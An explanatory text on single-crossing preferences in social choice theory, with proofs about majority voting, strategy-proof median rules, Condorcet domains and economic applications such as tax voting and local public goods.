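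The theorem restricts the paths that alternatives follow across the voters' rankings. In a narcissistic single-crossing profile, every path rises to the top and then falls, possibly with level stretches. As one moves away from a voter who ranks a first, any alternative that overtakes a stays above it, because their paths cross at most once, so a can only lose places. Deleting voters cannot create a dip in a path, so no path dips in a profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing. In the running example, the path of a dips, so the profile is not single-peaked. However, a profile without dips need not be single-peaked. For example, the profile with the two votes dabc and dcba is not single-peaked, although no path can dip when there are only two voters.

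#### Top monotonicity

Salvador Barberà and Bernardo Moreno (2011) developed top monotonicity, which Bredereck and colleagues describe as a common generalisation of single-peakedness and single-crossing. Top monotonicity also places the alternatives on an axis, but for rankings without ties its main requirement concerns only alternatives that are some voter's first choice. If such an alternative lies between a voter's favourite and a third alternative, the voter must prefer it to the third.

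Every single-peaked profile satisfies this condition, since single-peakedness requires the same of all alternatives. Every single-crossing profile also satisfies it, with the first voter's ranking as the axis. The proof above shows this, because it only uses the fact that some voter ranks b first. In the running example, the axis is cab. Only c and b are first choices, and they are at the two ends, so the condition does not restrict how voters rank a. In a narcissistic profile, every alternative is some voter's first choice, so the condition becomes single-peakedness.

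### Voters and alternatives on the same line

A profile is one-dimensional Euclidean if one can place the voters and the alternatives on a line so that each voter always prefers the nearer of two alternatives. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this model in 1950 under the name "unidimensional unfolding", and it is now a standard way to picture left-right politics.

Every Euclidean profile is both single-crossing and single-peaked. If a lies to the left of b, a voter prefers a to b exactly when the voter is to the left of the midpoint between a and b. The preference between a and b therefore switches at most once as we go through the voters from left to right, so the profile is single-crossing. A voter's k best alternatives are the k nearest, which form an interval, so the profile is single-peaked, with the order of the alternatives on the line as an axis.

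For example, if a is at 0, b at 2 and c at 5, the midpoints are 1 for {a, b}, 2.5 for {a, c} and 3.5 for {b, c}. Voters at 0, 2, 3 and 5 have the rankings abc, bac, bca and cba. One midpoint lies between each pair of neighbouring voters.

#### Both properties are not enough

Chen and colleagues give a profile that is single-peaked and single-crossing but not Euclidean. With letters in place of their numbers, the rankings are cbadef, cdbefa and edcfba. The profile is single-crossing with the rankings in this order, and single-peaked on the axis abcdef.

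The only axes are abcdef and its reversal. The voters' top two alternatives are b and c, c and d, and d and e, so b, c, d and e must appear in this order. The first voter's top three are a, b and c, so a must be next to b. The third voter's top four are c, d, e and f, so f must be next to e.

Any Euclidean placement must therefore have the alternatives in the order abcdef, from left to right or in mirror image. Suppose a is on the left, and let each letter also stand for the position of its alternative. Two preferences of each voter then give an inequality:

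| Voter | Preferences | The voter stands | It follows that |
|---|---|---|---|
| cbadef | c over b, a over d | right of (b + c)/2, left of (a + d)/2 | b − a < d − c |
| edcfba | e over d, c over f | right of (d + e)/2, left of (c + f)/2 | d − c < f − e |
| cdbefa | f over a, b over e | right of (a + f)/2, left of (b + e)/2 | f − e < b − a |

The gap between a and b must be smaller than the gap between c and d, which must be smaller than the gap between e and f, which must be smaller than the gap between a and b. This is impossible, so the profile has no Euclidean placement, even though the order of the alternatives and the order of the voters are both consistent.

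Coombs had already found a profile of this kind, with 16 voters and six alternatives. Chen and Grottke (2021), in *Small one-dimensional Euclidean preference profiles*, showed that the example with three voters and six alternatives is the smallest. They proved that every single-peaked profile with two voters is Euclidean by giving an algorithm that constructs a placement, starting with the alternatives between the two voters' favourites and working outwards. For up to five alternatives, they generated all profiles with both properties by computer, and a solver found a placement for each one. The placements are online, so others can check them by comparing distances.

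Chen and colleagues found infinitely many minimal non-Euclidean profiles, so no finite list of forbidden configurations can characterize Euclidean profiles. All of these profiles are single-peaked and single-crossing, so none contains a configuration from the finite lists for those two properties.

A fast test still exists, because the condition can be written as linear inequalities once the order of the alternatives is known. If a lies to the left of b, a voter at position v prefers a exactly when 2v < a + b. Linear programming, an efficient method for solving such inequalities, can then find positions or show that none exist. Chen and Grottke list three algorithms of this type, the earliest by Doignon and Falmagne in 1994.

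The restriction to a line matters because, in a plane, voters and alternatives can be placed so that ranking nearer alternatives higher produces Condorcet's three rankings. Elkind and colleagues note that m − 1 dimensions are enough to represent every profile with m alternatives, so the Euclidean condition restricts preferences only when the number of dimensions is small.

### How many rankings and how many lines

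An axis with m alternatives allows 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. Each can be built from the bottom up by repeatedly removing the leftmost or rightmost remaining alternative and ranking it just above those already removed. This involves m − 1 choices between two ends, after which the one alternative left is ranked first. A single-crossing profile, by contrast, contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings.

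| Alternatives | All rankings | Most in a single-peaked profile | Most in a single-crossing profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 29 |

With ten alternatives, a single-peaked collection can contain up to 512 different rankings, while a single-crossing one can contain at most 46. Single-crossing is therefore harder to satisfy in elections with many voters and varied ballots. With few voters it can be easier, since any two voters are single-crossing but not always single-peaked. Single-crossing also has the advantage of allowing more maximal collections. With four alternatives, there are 192 largest single-crossing collections, each with 7 rankings, and 12 largest single-peaked collections, each with 8 rankings, if an axis and its reversal count as one.

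A single-crossing voter order is unique up to reversal when all the rankings differ, but a single-peaked profile can have many axes. A single ranking of m alternatives has 2^(m−1) of them, because we can place the favourite first and then add the others in order of preference, each at the left or the right end.

Doignon and Falmagne showed how to find all the axes from one of them. Their method uses the sets of two or more alternatives that every voter ranks above all the others, including the set of all alternatives. Each such set is an interval of the axis, and reversing the order within it gives another axis. Every axis can be reached by such reversals, so with t such sets there are 2^t axes.

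For example, one of Escoffier and colleagues' profiles has two voters with the rankings gabfecd and agbcdfe. Both voters' top two alternatives are a and g, and their top three are a, b and g. Together with the set of all seven alternatives, this makes three sets and so eight axes. One is dcbagfe. Reversing {a, g} in it gives dcbgafe, and reversing {a, b, g} instead gives dcgabfe.

The more different rankings a single-peaked profile contains, the fewer axes it can have. Escoffier and colleagues proved that a profile with 2^j different rankings of m alternatives, for j from 1 to m − 1, has at most 2^(m−j) axes. With eight alternatives, for example, 2 different rankings can leave up to 128 axes, 16 can leave at most 16, and 128 leave only an axis and its reversal. In a narcissistic profile the axis is always unique up to reversal, because no smaller set of alternatives can be ranked above all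 the others by every voter. Such a set would have to contain every voter's first choice, and in a narcissistic profile every alternative is some voter's first choice.

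## What does single-crossing guarantee about majority voting and truthful voting?

With an odd number of voters, the middle voter in the single-crossing order is always a representative voter, meaning their whole ranking matches the majority relation. If the group chooses the middle voter's favourite, nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking. Weaker conditions also prevent majority cycles, but they don't guarantee a representative voter.

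### The middle voter's ranking

**Theorem (Rothstein).** If a single-crossing profile has an odd number of voters, its majority relation is the ranking of the middle voter in any single-crossing order.

*Proof.* Let n = 2k − 1, so that the middle voter stands at position k. Suppose this voter prefers a to b. The supporters of a form an initial or a final segment of the line, and this segment contains position k. It therefore contains the first k positions or the last k positions. Either way, at least k voters prefer a to b, which is more than half. ∎

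The majority relation is therefore a ranking, with no cycles. The same voter decides every pair, whichever alternatives are available. In the running example without V3, the voters are ordered V1 (cab), V4 (cba), V2 (bca). Alternative c beats b and b beats a, each by two votes to one, and c beats a unanimously, which gives V4's ranking.

With an even number of voters, n = 2k, there are two middle voters. If both prefer a to b, the supporters of a include the first k + 1 or the last k + 1 voters, so a wins. If they disagree, the cut point lies between them and the vote is k to k. A strict majority therefore prefers one alternative to another exactly when both middle voters do, and all other pairs are tied. *Representative Voter Theorems* (Rothstein, 1991) covers both odd and even cases with one definition. If a representative voter prefers x to y, then x beats y when the number of voters is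 odd, and beats or ties with y when it is even.

The middle voters of the running example are V4 (cba) and V2 (bca). Both rank a last, but they disagree about b and c, so b and c tie and both beat a.

If V4 votes cab instead, the middle rankings are cab and bca, which agree only that c is better than a. Then c beats a by three votes to one, but a ties with b, and b ties with c. A tie is therefore not like indifference in one person's ranking, where c could not be better than a if both were as good as b. The strict majority relation still has no cycles, because any cycle would also have to appear in both middle voters' rankings, which is impossible. A middle voter's favourite never loses to another alternative, because the two middle voters cannot both prefer that alternative. Counting one middle voter twice, as when a chair has a casting vote, settles all ties in that voter's favour.

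### A median voter need not be representative

Single-peaked profiles with an odd number of voters also have no majority cycles. The winner is x, the first choice of the median voter when voters are sorted by where their first choices lie on the axis. If y lies to the left of x, the median voter and everyone further right prefer x to y, and they are a majority. The same argument applies to alternatives to the right of x. This result, the median voter theorem, concerns only the winner.

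Elkind and colleagues show the limits of the theorem with the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on the axis abcd. The median voter's ranking is bcda, and b beats every other alternative. But the majority relation is bcad, which no voter holds. The median voter prefers d to a, and the other two voters disagree.

This is because the median voter can change with the available alternatives. Without b and c, the voters' first choices are a, d and a, so the voter with bcda is no longer the median. The majority relation is still single-peaked on the same axis, as it is for every single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters.

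These three voters form a gamma configuration because each is alone on one pair. The voter with abcd is alone on {a, b}, the voter with bcda on {a, d}, and the voter with cbad on {b, c}. Three voters lack a representative voter only in such a configuration, because a voter who is never alone agrees with at least one other voter on every pair and therefore holds the majority ranking. So three voters have a representative voter if and only if their profile is single-crossing.

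Puppe and Slinko extended this to sets of rankings from which any odd number of voters may choose freely. If every resulting profile has a representative voter, the set is single-crossing, apart from one kind of exception with exactly four rankings. This is because three voters whose rankings form a gamma configuration have no representative voter. A set without a gamma configuration is single-crossing unless it consists of four rankings that form a delta configuration, such as abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. Voters with these rankings disagree only on {a, b} and {c, d}, and the four rankings cover every combination of opinions on the two pairs. If all four occur, some voter therefore agrees with the majority on both pairs. If at most three occur, the profile is single-crossing and the theorem applies.

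### Why lying does not help under the median rule

A voting rule chooses one alternative from the submitted rankings. It is strategy-proof if no voter can get an alternative they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. With an odd number of voters, the median rule chooses the middle voter's favourite. Whether it is strategy-proof depends on which false rankings a voter may submit.

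Under the strictest assumption, something observable, such as age, fixes each voter's place in the line, and voters must submit rankings that fit their places. Then nobody can change who is in the middle, and the middle voter already gets their favourite.

A more permissive assumption allows any false ranking that keeps the profile single-crossing. A voter could then move along the line and change who is in the middle. Suppose x wins under honest voting, and a voter prefers y. The majority that prefers x to y does not include this voter, so its ballots stay the same. Therefore x still beats y, and y cannot win. The same argument applies to a group of voters who all prefer y.

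If voters may submit any ranking, the profile may stop being single-crossing, and then there is no middle voter to look for. The rule can instead fix a line of alternatives in advance, using the first voter's true ranking with the favourite on the left, and choose the median of the submitted first choices, which exists for any ballots. When everyone votes truthfully, this median is the middle voter's favourite, because the voters' true first choices move along the line in one direction. If an earlier voter's favourite is x and a later voter's is y, support switches from x to y. It can switch only once, so the first voter also prefers x to y, and x lies to the left of y.

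**Claim.** If the true preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, no voter gains under this rule by submitting any false ranking.

*Proof.* Let x be the outcome under honest voting, which is the middle voter's favourite.

- Take a voter to the right of the middle voter. This voter's favourite is x or lies to the right of x, so a false ballot can only move the median to the left, to some y. The first voter prefers y to x and the middle voter prefers x to y. Everyone after the middle voter therefore prefers x.
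- Take a voter to the left of the middle voter. A false ballot can only move the median to the right, to some y. The first voter and the middle voter both prefer x to y, so everyone between them does too.

The middle voter already has their favourite. ∎

In the running example with a fifth voter V5, who also votes bca, the line of alternatives is c, a, b and the first choices are c, c, b, b, b. The median is b, which V1 ranks last. If V1 put a or b first instead of c, the median would still be b.

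Saporiti and Tohmé showed that groups of voters also cannot manipulate the median rule by casting false ballots. Saporiti proved this for arbitrary false rankings because an organiser, who cannot observe voters' preferences, would find it hard to justify rejecting a ballot as inadmissible.

### All the strategy-proof rules

Saporiti then asked which other rules are strategy-proof when each of the n voters may hold any ranking in a maximal single-crossing set, meaning one to which no ranking can be added without breaking single-crossing. The rules must be anonymous, meaning that it makes no difference who submits which ranking, and unanimous, meaning that an alternative wins if everyone ranks it first.

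**Theorem (Saporiti).** A rule on a maximal single-crossing set is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof if and only if it always chooses the median of the n voters' first choices and n − 1 fixed ballots, each for an alternative that some ranking in the set places first.

The fixed ballots, often called "phantom voters", are part of the rule and don't depend on what the voters submit. The economist Hervé Moulin found the same kind of rule for single-peaked preferences in 1980, but in his rule a fixed ballot can be for any alternative. The real votes and fixed ballots total 2n − 1, an odd number, so the median is always a single alternative.

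The four rankings of the running example form a maximal single-crossing set, in which only b and c are first choices. With four voters there are three fixed ballots, and c wins if at least four of the seven entries are for c. This gives four rules:

| Fixed ballots for c | Fixed ballots for b | Voters who must rank c first for c to win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 1 | at least 2 |
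| 1 | 2 | at least 3 |
| 0 | 3 | all 4 |

In the running example, two voters rank c first, so c wins under the first two rules and b wins under the others. The fixed ballots therefore break the tie between b and c. If the number of voters is odd and half of the fixed ballots are at each end of the line of alternatives, the rule is the ordinary median rule.

The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rules exist. Saporiti first proves that a strategy-proof rule can use only the voters' first choices. With all ballots but one held constant, let L be the outcome if the remaining voter submits the leftmost ranking in the set, and R the outcome if they submit the rightmost. The rule must then choose the median of L, R and this voter's first choice. Applying this to each voter in turn determines every outcome from the outcomes of profiles in which each voter submits one of the two extreme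 rankings. By anonymity, only the number of voters at each end matters, which leaves n + 1 such profiles. Unanimity settles the two in which everyone submits the same ranking, and the outcomes of the other n − 1 are the fixed ballots.

A fixed ballot for an alternative that nobody ranks first can make lying worthwhile. Suppose the voters are V1 (cab), V4 (cba) and V3 (bac), with one fixed ballot for a and one for b. Ordered along the axis cab, the entries are c, c, a, b, b, so the median is a, which V4 ranks last. If V4 submits bac instead, the entries are c, a, b, b, b, and b wins, which V4 prefers to a. The proof for the median rule does not apply here because it requires the outcome to be some voter's favourite. Moulin's rules avoid this problem when preferences are single-peaked, but V4's ranking is not single-peaked on this axis.

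The set must be maximal for the theorem to hold. Suppose there are two voters and the only possible rankings are abc and cba. A rule that picks the voters' shared first choice when they agree and b when they disagree satisfies all three conditions, but b is nobody's first choice.

Every alternative that can win under Saporiti's rules is the first choice in some ranking of the set. If we delete the other alternatives, the rankings of those left form a narcissistic single-crossing set, which is single-peaked. Truthful voting therefore still depends on single-peakedness, but only among the possible winners.

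### Conditions that only rule out cycles

Amartya Sen introduced a weaker condition, value restriction, in 1966. It requires every set of three alternatives to include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) lists these as nine "laws" for each set of three, one for each combination of alternative and position.

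The hexagon of rankings shows why this is the right condition. Condorcet's rankings abc, cab and bca are on every other corner, and acb, cba and bac, which also form a cycle, are on the other three. To avoid both cycles, a set of rankings must omit at least one corner from each group. Any two omitted corners, one from each group, are either neighbours or opposite each other. If they are neighbours, some alternative is never first (a, when abc and acb are omitted) or never last (b, when acb and cab are omitted). If they are opposite, some alternative is never second (a, when cab and bac are omitted). Value restriction therefore holds exactly when neither cycle occurs among any three alternatives.

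If a profile with an odd number of voters has a majority cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, any two of these majorities share a voter. The shared voters rank these alternatives abc, bca and cab, so the profile violates value restriction. Conversely, any set of rankings that violates value restriction contains three rankings that produce a majority cycle when three voters hold one each. A single profile can violate value restriction and still have no majority cycle. For example, if three of five voters vote cab and the other two vote abc and bca, the majority relation is cab.

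Every single-crossing profile is value-restricted, since it cannot contain Condorcet's rankings. The converse is false. For example, the rankings abc, acb, cba and bca are value-restricted because a is never second, but they form a delta configuration and so are not single-crossing.

A set of rankings is cycle-free if the majority relation never has a cycle, however many voters hold each ranking. The literature calls such sets Condorcet domains. They can be much larger than single-crossing sets, as the figures given by Elkind and colleagues show:

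| Alternatives | Most rankings in a cycle-free set | Most rankings in a single-crossing set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 |
| 6 | 45 | 16 |
| 7 | at least 100 | 22 |
| 8 | at least 222 | 29 |

In *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023), Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues have since used a supercomputer to list every maximal cycle-free set for up to seven alternatives. A cycle-free set is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible.

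### When a single-crossing set cannot grow

Puppe and Slinko showed that a maximal single-crossing set, which is a chain of neighbour swaps from a ranking to its reversal, is also a maximal cycle-free set if and only if every two successive swaps have an alternative in common. With three alternatives this always holds, because any two pairs share an alternative. With four alternatives, the condition holds for the chain

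abcd, acbd, acdb, adcb, dacb, dcab, dcba.

Its swaps are {b, c}, {b, d}, {c, d}, {a, d}, {a, c} and {a, b}. It fails for the chain

abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbda, cdba, dcba,

because {a, d} and {b, c} are successive swaps with nothing in common. Swapping b and c before a and d gives a new ranking, cbad, which can join the set without creating a cycle. To see this, note that no three alternatives include both pairs. On any three alternatives, cbad therefore agrees with one of the rankings already in the set.

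This argument shows that the condition is necessary. Galambos and Reiner proved in 2008 that the maximal cycle-free set containing a chain consists of all the rankings reachable by repeatedly reversing the order of two successive swaps that have no alternative in common. If a chain has no such swaps, nothing can be added to it, so the condition is also sufficient. Of the 16 chains that start from a given ranking of four alternatives, four satisfy the condition. Another four can be extended to eight rankings, and the remaining eight to nine, the most that a cycle-free set on four alternatives can have.

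### Is single-crossing too restrictive?

Value restriction allows more profiles and still prevents cycles, so some authors find narrower conditions less interesting. Elkind and colleagues consider this a fair point if the only aim is to escape the impossibility theorems. Truthful voting does not require single-crossing either. By the argument about majorities, choosing the alternative that beats all others is strategy-proof on any cycle-free set when the number of voters is odd. Puppe and Slinko also constructed many other strategy-proof rules for every cycle-free set that contains the majority relations of its own odd profiles. On single-crossing sets, the anonymous rules among these are exactly Saporiti's. Puppe and Slinko left open whether their construction gives every anonymous strategy-proof rule on other sets.

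However, adding cbad to the chain that fails the condition above produces the set of all eight single-peaked rankings on the axis abcd. Three voters with the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad then have no representative voter. Adding any new ranking to a maximal single-crossing set with four or more alternatives has the same effect. The enlarged set has at least eight rankings and is not single-crossing, so it contains a gamma configuration.

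Value restriction also provides less structure for computation. It limits how voters rank any three alternatives but does not place the voters or the alternatives on a line. Elkind and colleagues argue that this is too little structure for tasks such as efficiently choosing a committee under rules that are hard to compute in general.

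## Where do economic models assume single-crossing preferences?

Economists assume single-crossing preferences in models of taxation, local public services, coalitions, constitutions and random choice. In most of these models, people differ in one trait, such as income, and the modeller derives their preference rankings from it. The trait also gives the voter order, so nobody has to search for one.

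### Voting on a tax rate

Five voters have incomes of 10, 40, 60, 60 and 330, an average of 100. They vote on a proportional income tax, and the government pays the revenue back in equal shares. Suppose that at rate t a share t of the revenue goes on collection costs. A voter with income y then ends up with

(1 − t)y + 100t(1 − t).

The voters choose between rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Comparing what two rates leave a voter gives a cut-off in income for each pair:

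- 0.25 is better than 0 if 0.75y + 18.75 > y, which means y < 75.
- 0.5 is better than 0 if 0.5y + 25 > y, which means y < 50.
- 0.5 is better than 0.25 if 0.5y + 25 > 0.75y + 18.75, which means y < 25.

| Income | Left at rate 0 | Left at 0.25 | Left at 0.5 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26.25 | 30 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 48.75 | 45 | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| 60 (two voters) | 60 | 63.75 | 55 | 0.25, 0, 0.5 |
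| 330 | 330 | 266.25 | 190 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |

The order in which voters rank each pair of rates switches once as income rises, so the profile is single-crossing. The middle voter has an income of 60, so the majority ranking is 0.25, 0, 0.5. Pairwise votes give the same ranking, with 0.25 beating each of the other rates by four votes to one and 0 beating 0.5 by three to two.

With more rates on the ballot, every pair still has one cut-off, because for any rates s < t, a voter prefers t to s exactly when y < 100(1 − s − t).

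Single-crossing also holds whatever the shape of the revenue curve. If everyone receives a grant G(t) at rate t, a voter with income y prefers t to a lower rate s exactly when y < (G(t) − G(s))/(t − s), so there is again a single income cut-off. Suppose a small tax is expensive to collect, so that the grants at rates 0, 0.25 and 0.5 are 0, 5 and 25. The poorest voter ranks 0 last, the voters with 40 and 60 rank 0.25 last, and the richest ranks 0.5 last. Because three different alternatives are ranked last, the profile is not single-peaked, but it is still single-crossing. Saporiti gives voting over taxes that distort people's behaviour as a standard case where single-peakedness can fail and single-crossing can hold.

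### Conditions on utility

Economists get single-crossing rankings from a trait θ by putting a condition on u(x, θ), the utility that a person with trait θ gets from alternative x. The simplest condition is increasing differences, which means that the alternatives are ordered and the gain from moving to a later one grows with θ. In the tax example, with the rates ordered from high to low, the gain from a lower rate grows with income.

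Single-crossing differences is a weaker condition. The gain may change sign only once, from negative to positive, but it need not grow. For example, gains of −1, 3 and 2 for three successive people satisfy it. Only the sign matters for a ranking, so the condition still holds after any rescaling of a person's utility that keeps the ranking the same.

The Spence–Mirrlees condition expresses the same idea with indifference curves. Suppose a policy consists of a tax rate and a grant. If the rate rises by one percentage point, a voter with income y needs an extra grant of y/100 to be equally well off. This amount increases with income, so richer voters have steeper indifference curves, and the curves of two voters with different incomes cross only once. In general, the condition requires this rate of exchange between two goods, the marginal rate of substitution, to increase with the trait. Saporiti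 notes that the condition is equivalent to single-crossing if utility is differentiable and the indifference curves meet some mild requirements.

Single-crossing is also called the Spence–Mirrlees condition, after Michael Spence and James Mirrlees. In Spence's 1973 model of the job market, workers get education to show employers their ability. Education is easier for more able workers, so they need a smaller rise in wages to get more of it. In any equilibrium, they therefore get at least as much education as less able workers.

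### Orders fixed in advance

Economic models that assume single-crossing preferences fix the order of people and alternatives in advance. If y is to the right of x and someone prefers y to x, everyone to that person's right must also prefer y. The condition on preference profiles requires only that the voters can be put in some order where, for each pair of alternatives, all those who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other.

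Single-crossing can be defined with or without a line of alternatives. When there are finitely many alternatives and the rankings have no ties, either definition can be turned into the other, by dropping the line or by using the first voter's ranking as the line. In the tax example, the poorest voter's ranking gives the line 0.5, 0.25, 0.

The difference matters when the modeller chooses a poor ordering. Suppose the five taxpayers, ordered by age, have incomes of 40, 10, 60, 330 and 60. Only the voter with income 10 prefers a tax rate of 0.5 to 0.25, and that voter stands between two who prefer 0.25, so the economists' condition fails. The profile is still single-crossing, because the condition holds when the voters are ordered by income.

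The economists' condition can also fail because the line of alternatives is wrong. The running example is single-crossing in the voter order V1, V4, V2, V3, with c, a, b as its line of alternatives. If the alternatives are arranged alphabetically instead, support moves right from a to b but left from c to b. Reversing the voters reverses both movements, so the condition still fails.

*Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) does not assume that the alternatives are ordered in advance, and neither does the single-crossing condition on preference profiles. It shows that, apart from complications with ties, single-crossing differences are equivalent to interval choice, meaning that the people who choose any given alternative from any set form an interval.

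If rankings have no ties and two people choose x from a menu, both prefer x to everything else on it. In a single-crossing order, everyone between them does too, and therefore also chooses x. Conversely, if the people who choose each alternative from any menu of two are consecutive in the order, the order is single-crossing by definition.

Economists usually want the lines fixed so they can predict a direction, for example that poorer voters choose higher taxes. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) found the exact conditions under which the best choices move in one direction as a parameter changes, and applied them to firms, consumers and games. In *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, Amir and Rietzke (2025) show that much weaker conditions are enough to compare just two decision makers, such as a monopolist and a social planner.

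### Taxes, towns and coalitions

In Roberts's 1977 model, people choose how much to work, so their preferences over tax rates need not be single-peaked. He assumed that ranking people by income gives the same order under every tax schedule, which makes the voter with the median income decisive.

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard (1981) used a decisive median voter to explain the size of government. In the example, a voter with income y below 100 most prefers a tax rate of (1 − y/100)/2. With every rate on the ballot, the median income of 60 leads to a rate of 0.2. If the median were 40 and the average still 100, the rate would be 0.3. In general, taxes rise as the median falls further below the average. Single-crossing identifies the decisive voter, and the prediction follows from that voter's interests.

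In models of local public goods, such as those of Frank Westhoff (1977) and Dennis Epple and Glenn Platt (1998), households choose a town as well as a policy. Suppose a household values a town at its service level times the income left after the local charge. One town offers level 1 for free, a second offers level 2 for a charge of 20, and a third offers level 3 for a charge of 50. Households with incomes below 40 choose the free town, those between 40 and 110 choose the second, and those above 110 choose the third.

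The households that choose each town form an interval of incomes, so the towns are separated by income. Residents' preferences over local policy are still single-crossing, so the median resident decides when they vote. Real towns are less neatly sorted. Epple and Platt let households differ in tastes as well as income, so sorting by income holds only among households with the same tastes.

Demange applied the idea to stable coalitions in 1994. Suppose everyone lives under policy x, and a group could break away and adopt y. If two members prefer y to x, so does everyone between them in a single-crossing order. So if adding members never hurts a breakaway group, the modeller only needs to check intervals, meaning groups of people who are consecutive in that order. With twenty people, there are 210 intervals to check instead of 1,048,575 groups.

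### Voting on the voting rule

Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules a society would keep if it used them to vote on the rules themselves. The n voters face choices between the status quo and a change. Under rule s, the change passes if at least s voters support it. Voter i supports the change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and gets utility 1 if their preferred side wins and 0 otherwise.

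These assumptions already make preferences over rules single-crossing. Raising the threshold from s to s + 1 matters only if exactly s voters support the change, which then fails instead of passing. Let qᵢ be the probability that voter i is among the supporters, given that there are exactly s of them. The voter's expected gain from the higher threshold is

P(exactly s supporters) × (1 − 2qᵢ).

The first factor is the same for everyone, and qᵢ is larger for voters with a larger pᵢ. Voters who are more likely to want change therefore gain less from each one-step rise in the threshold, and hence from any rise. Ordering the voters by pᵢ gives a single-crossing order.

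The majority relation over rules is then well behaved, but that does not determine which rule survives. Barberà and Jackson call rule s self-stable if no other rule is preferred to it by s or more voters. In their example, three voters have probability 1/2 and favour threshold 2, one has probability 3/8 and favours 3, and one has probability 3/16 and favours 4.

Under rule 3, the three voters who like rule 2 best have enough votes to lower the threshold. Under rule 2, the other two voters have enough votes to raise it again. Under rule 4, four voters have enough votes to switch to rule 3. Since everyone also wants to leave rules 1 and 5, no rule is self-stable.

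The median voter's favourite rule is 2, but a proposal can pass under rule 2 without a majority, so the median voter does not decide the vote. Barberà and Jackson suggest this instability as one reason constitutions often set a separate, stricter rule for amendments. Using simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the rule is always stable, because simple majority maximises the sum of the voters' expected utilities, so no other rule can be better for all of them.

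### Random choice

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same alternative. In a random utility model, this happens because a ranking is drawn at random each time. But different sets of rankings can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose one person ranks the options abcd or badc with equal probability, and another ranks them abdc or bacd with equal probability. Both people choose a and b equally often when both are available, and always choose whichever one is available when the other is not. When only c and d are available, both choose each equally often. Their choice frequencies are therefore the same for every menu.

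*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) resolves this by requiring the rankings to be single-crossing. The line of alternatives must be fixed in advance, because any two rankings form a single-crossing profile. If the line is abcd, later rankings may differ from earlier ones only by favouring alternatives further right. The pair abcd and badc meets this condition, since support moves from a to b and from c to d. The other pair fails because, in either order, one of the two moves is to the left.

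Choices between two alternatives then reveal the rankings. If x lies to the left of y, the probability of choosing x over y is the position of the pair's cut point along the line of draws. Together, the cut points determine every ranking and its probability.

Apesteguia and colleagues characterise such behaviour by two conditions. Monotonicity requires that adding an alternative never raises the probability of choosing another. Centrality applies to any three alternatives x, y and z that lie in this order on the line. If the person sometimes chooses y from all three, then removing z must not change the probability of choosing x, and removing x must not change the probability of choosing z.

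This is because any draw that ranks x above y comes before a draw under which y is chosen. That later draw also ranks y above z, so the earlier one must too. Under the earlier draw, x is therefore chosen whether or not z is available.

### Houses and herds

Some recent work uses single-crossing to limit what unknown rankings could be. Salman, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, study tenants who receive homes from an authority and then swap them. The authority sees who had which home before and after, and wants to know whether preferences exist under which no group could have done better by trading its original homes among its members. Salman and colleagues group households into types and assume that each type shares one ranking, but the question is still NP-complete, which means that no fast method for all cases is known or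 expected.

If types and homes each have a natural order, for example by income and by quality, a model can require that whenever a type prefers the better of two homes, every higher type does too. To describe all preferences, it is then enough to know how many types prefer the better home in each pair. If home a is better than b and b is better than c, the number for {a, c} must lie between those for {a, b} and {b, c}, because otherwise some type would have cyclic preferences. The income cut-offs in the tax example follow the same rule, since the cut-off of 50 for the two extreme rates lies between 25 and 75.

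For a fixed number of homes, the test takes polynomial time in the size of the market. Each swap also rules out some preferences. If a higher type trades the better home for the worse one while a lower type does the opposite, no single-crossing preferences fit.

Salman and colleagues applied their tests to 18 English local authorities with 2,266 individuals, and the single-crossing test took well under a second for each authority. But they had to reconstruct the swaps from two snapshots of administrative data, and the test results changed with how they grouped households, so the study is better evidence about the method than about English housing.

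Models of social learning put states of the world, rather than voters, in a linear order. People act one after another, and each sees a private signal and the earlier actions. Society may learn the right action, or everyone may copy a wrong one, which economists call herding. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, shows that with three or more states the outcome can depend on people's initial beliefs.

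This dependence disappears under a few conditions, including that higher signals point to higher states and that each action is best in an interval of states. If every state has a unique best action, single-crossing differences guarantee the second condition, but they are not necessary for it.

In Chen's example, investors choose whether to buy an asset. Buying is better when the asset is undervalued, because the price will recover, and also when it is overvalued, because a bubble may carry it higher. Not buying is better when the price is fair. The preference therefore switches twice as the state moves from undervalued to overvalued, and for some initial beliefs everyone buys regardless of the signals.

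Adding the option to sell a small amount, which is best when the asset is overvalued, restores learning from all initial beliefs, at least when the noise in the signals is normally distributed. Each action is now best in one state. Preferences are still not single-crossing, because the preference between buying and not buying switches twice.

### Several policy dimensions

The trait has to be one-dimensional, or at least behave as if it were. Suppose the voters also decide whether to build a road, which only car owners want. Two voters have an income of 60 and two have 330, and one voter in each pair owns a car. These four voters hold all four combinations of opinion on tax rate 0 versus 0.25 and road versus no road. This is a delta configuration, so no voter order makes preferences over packages of a tax rate and a road decision single-crossing. If only the poor owned cars, income would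 order the voters on both questions.

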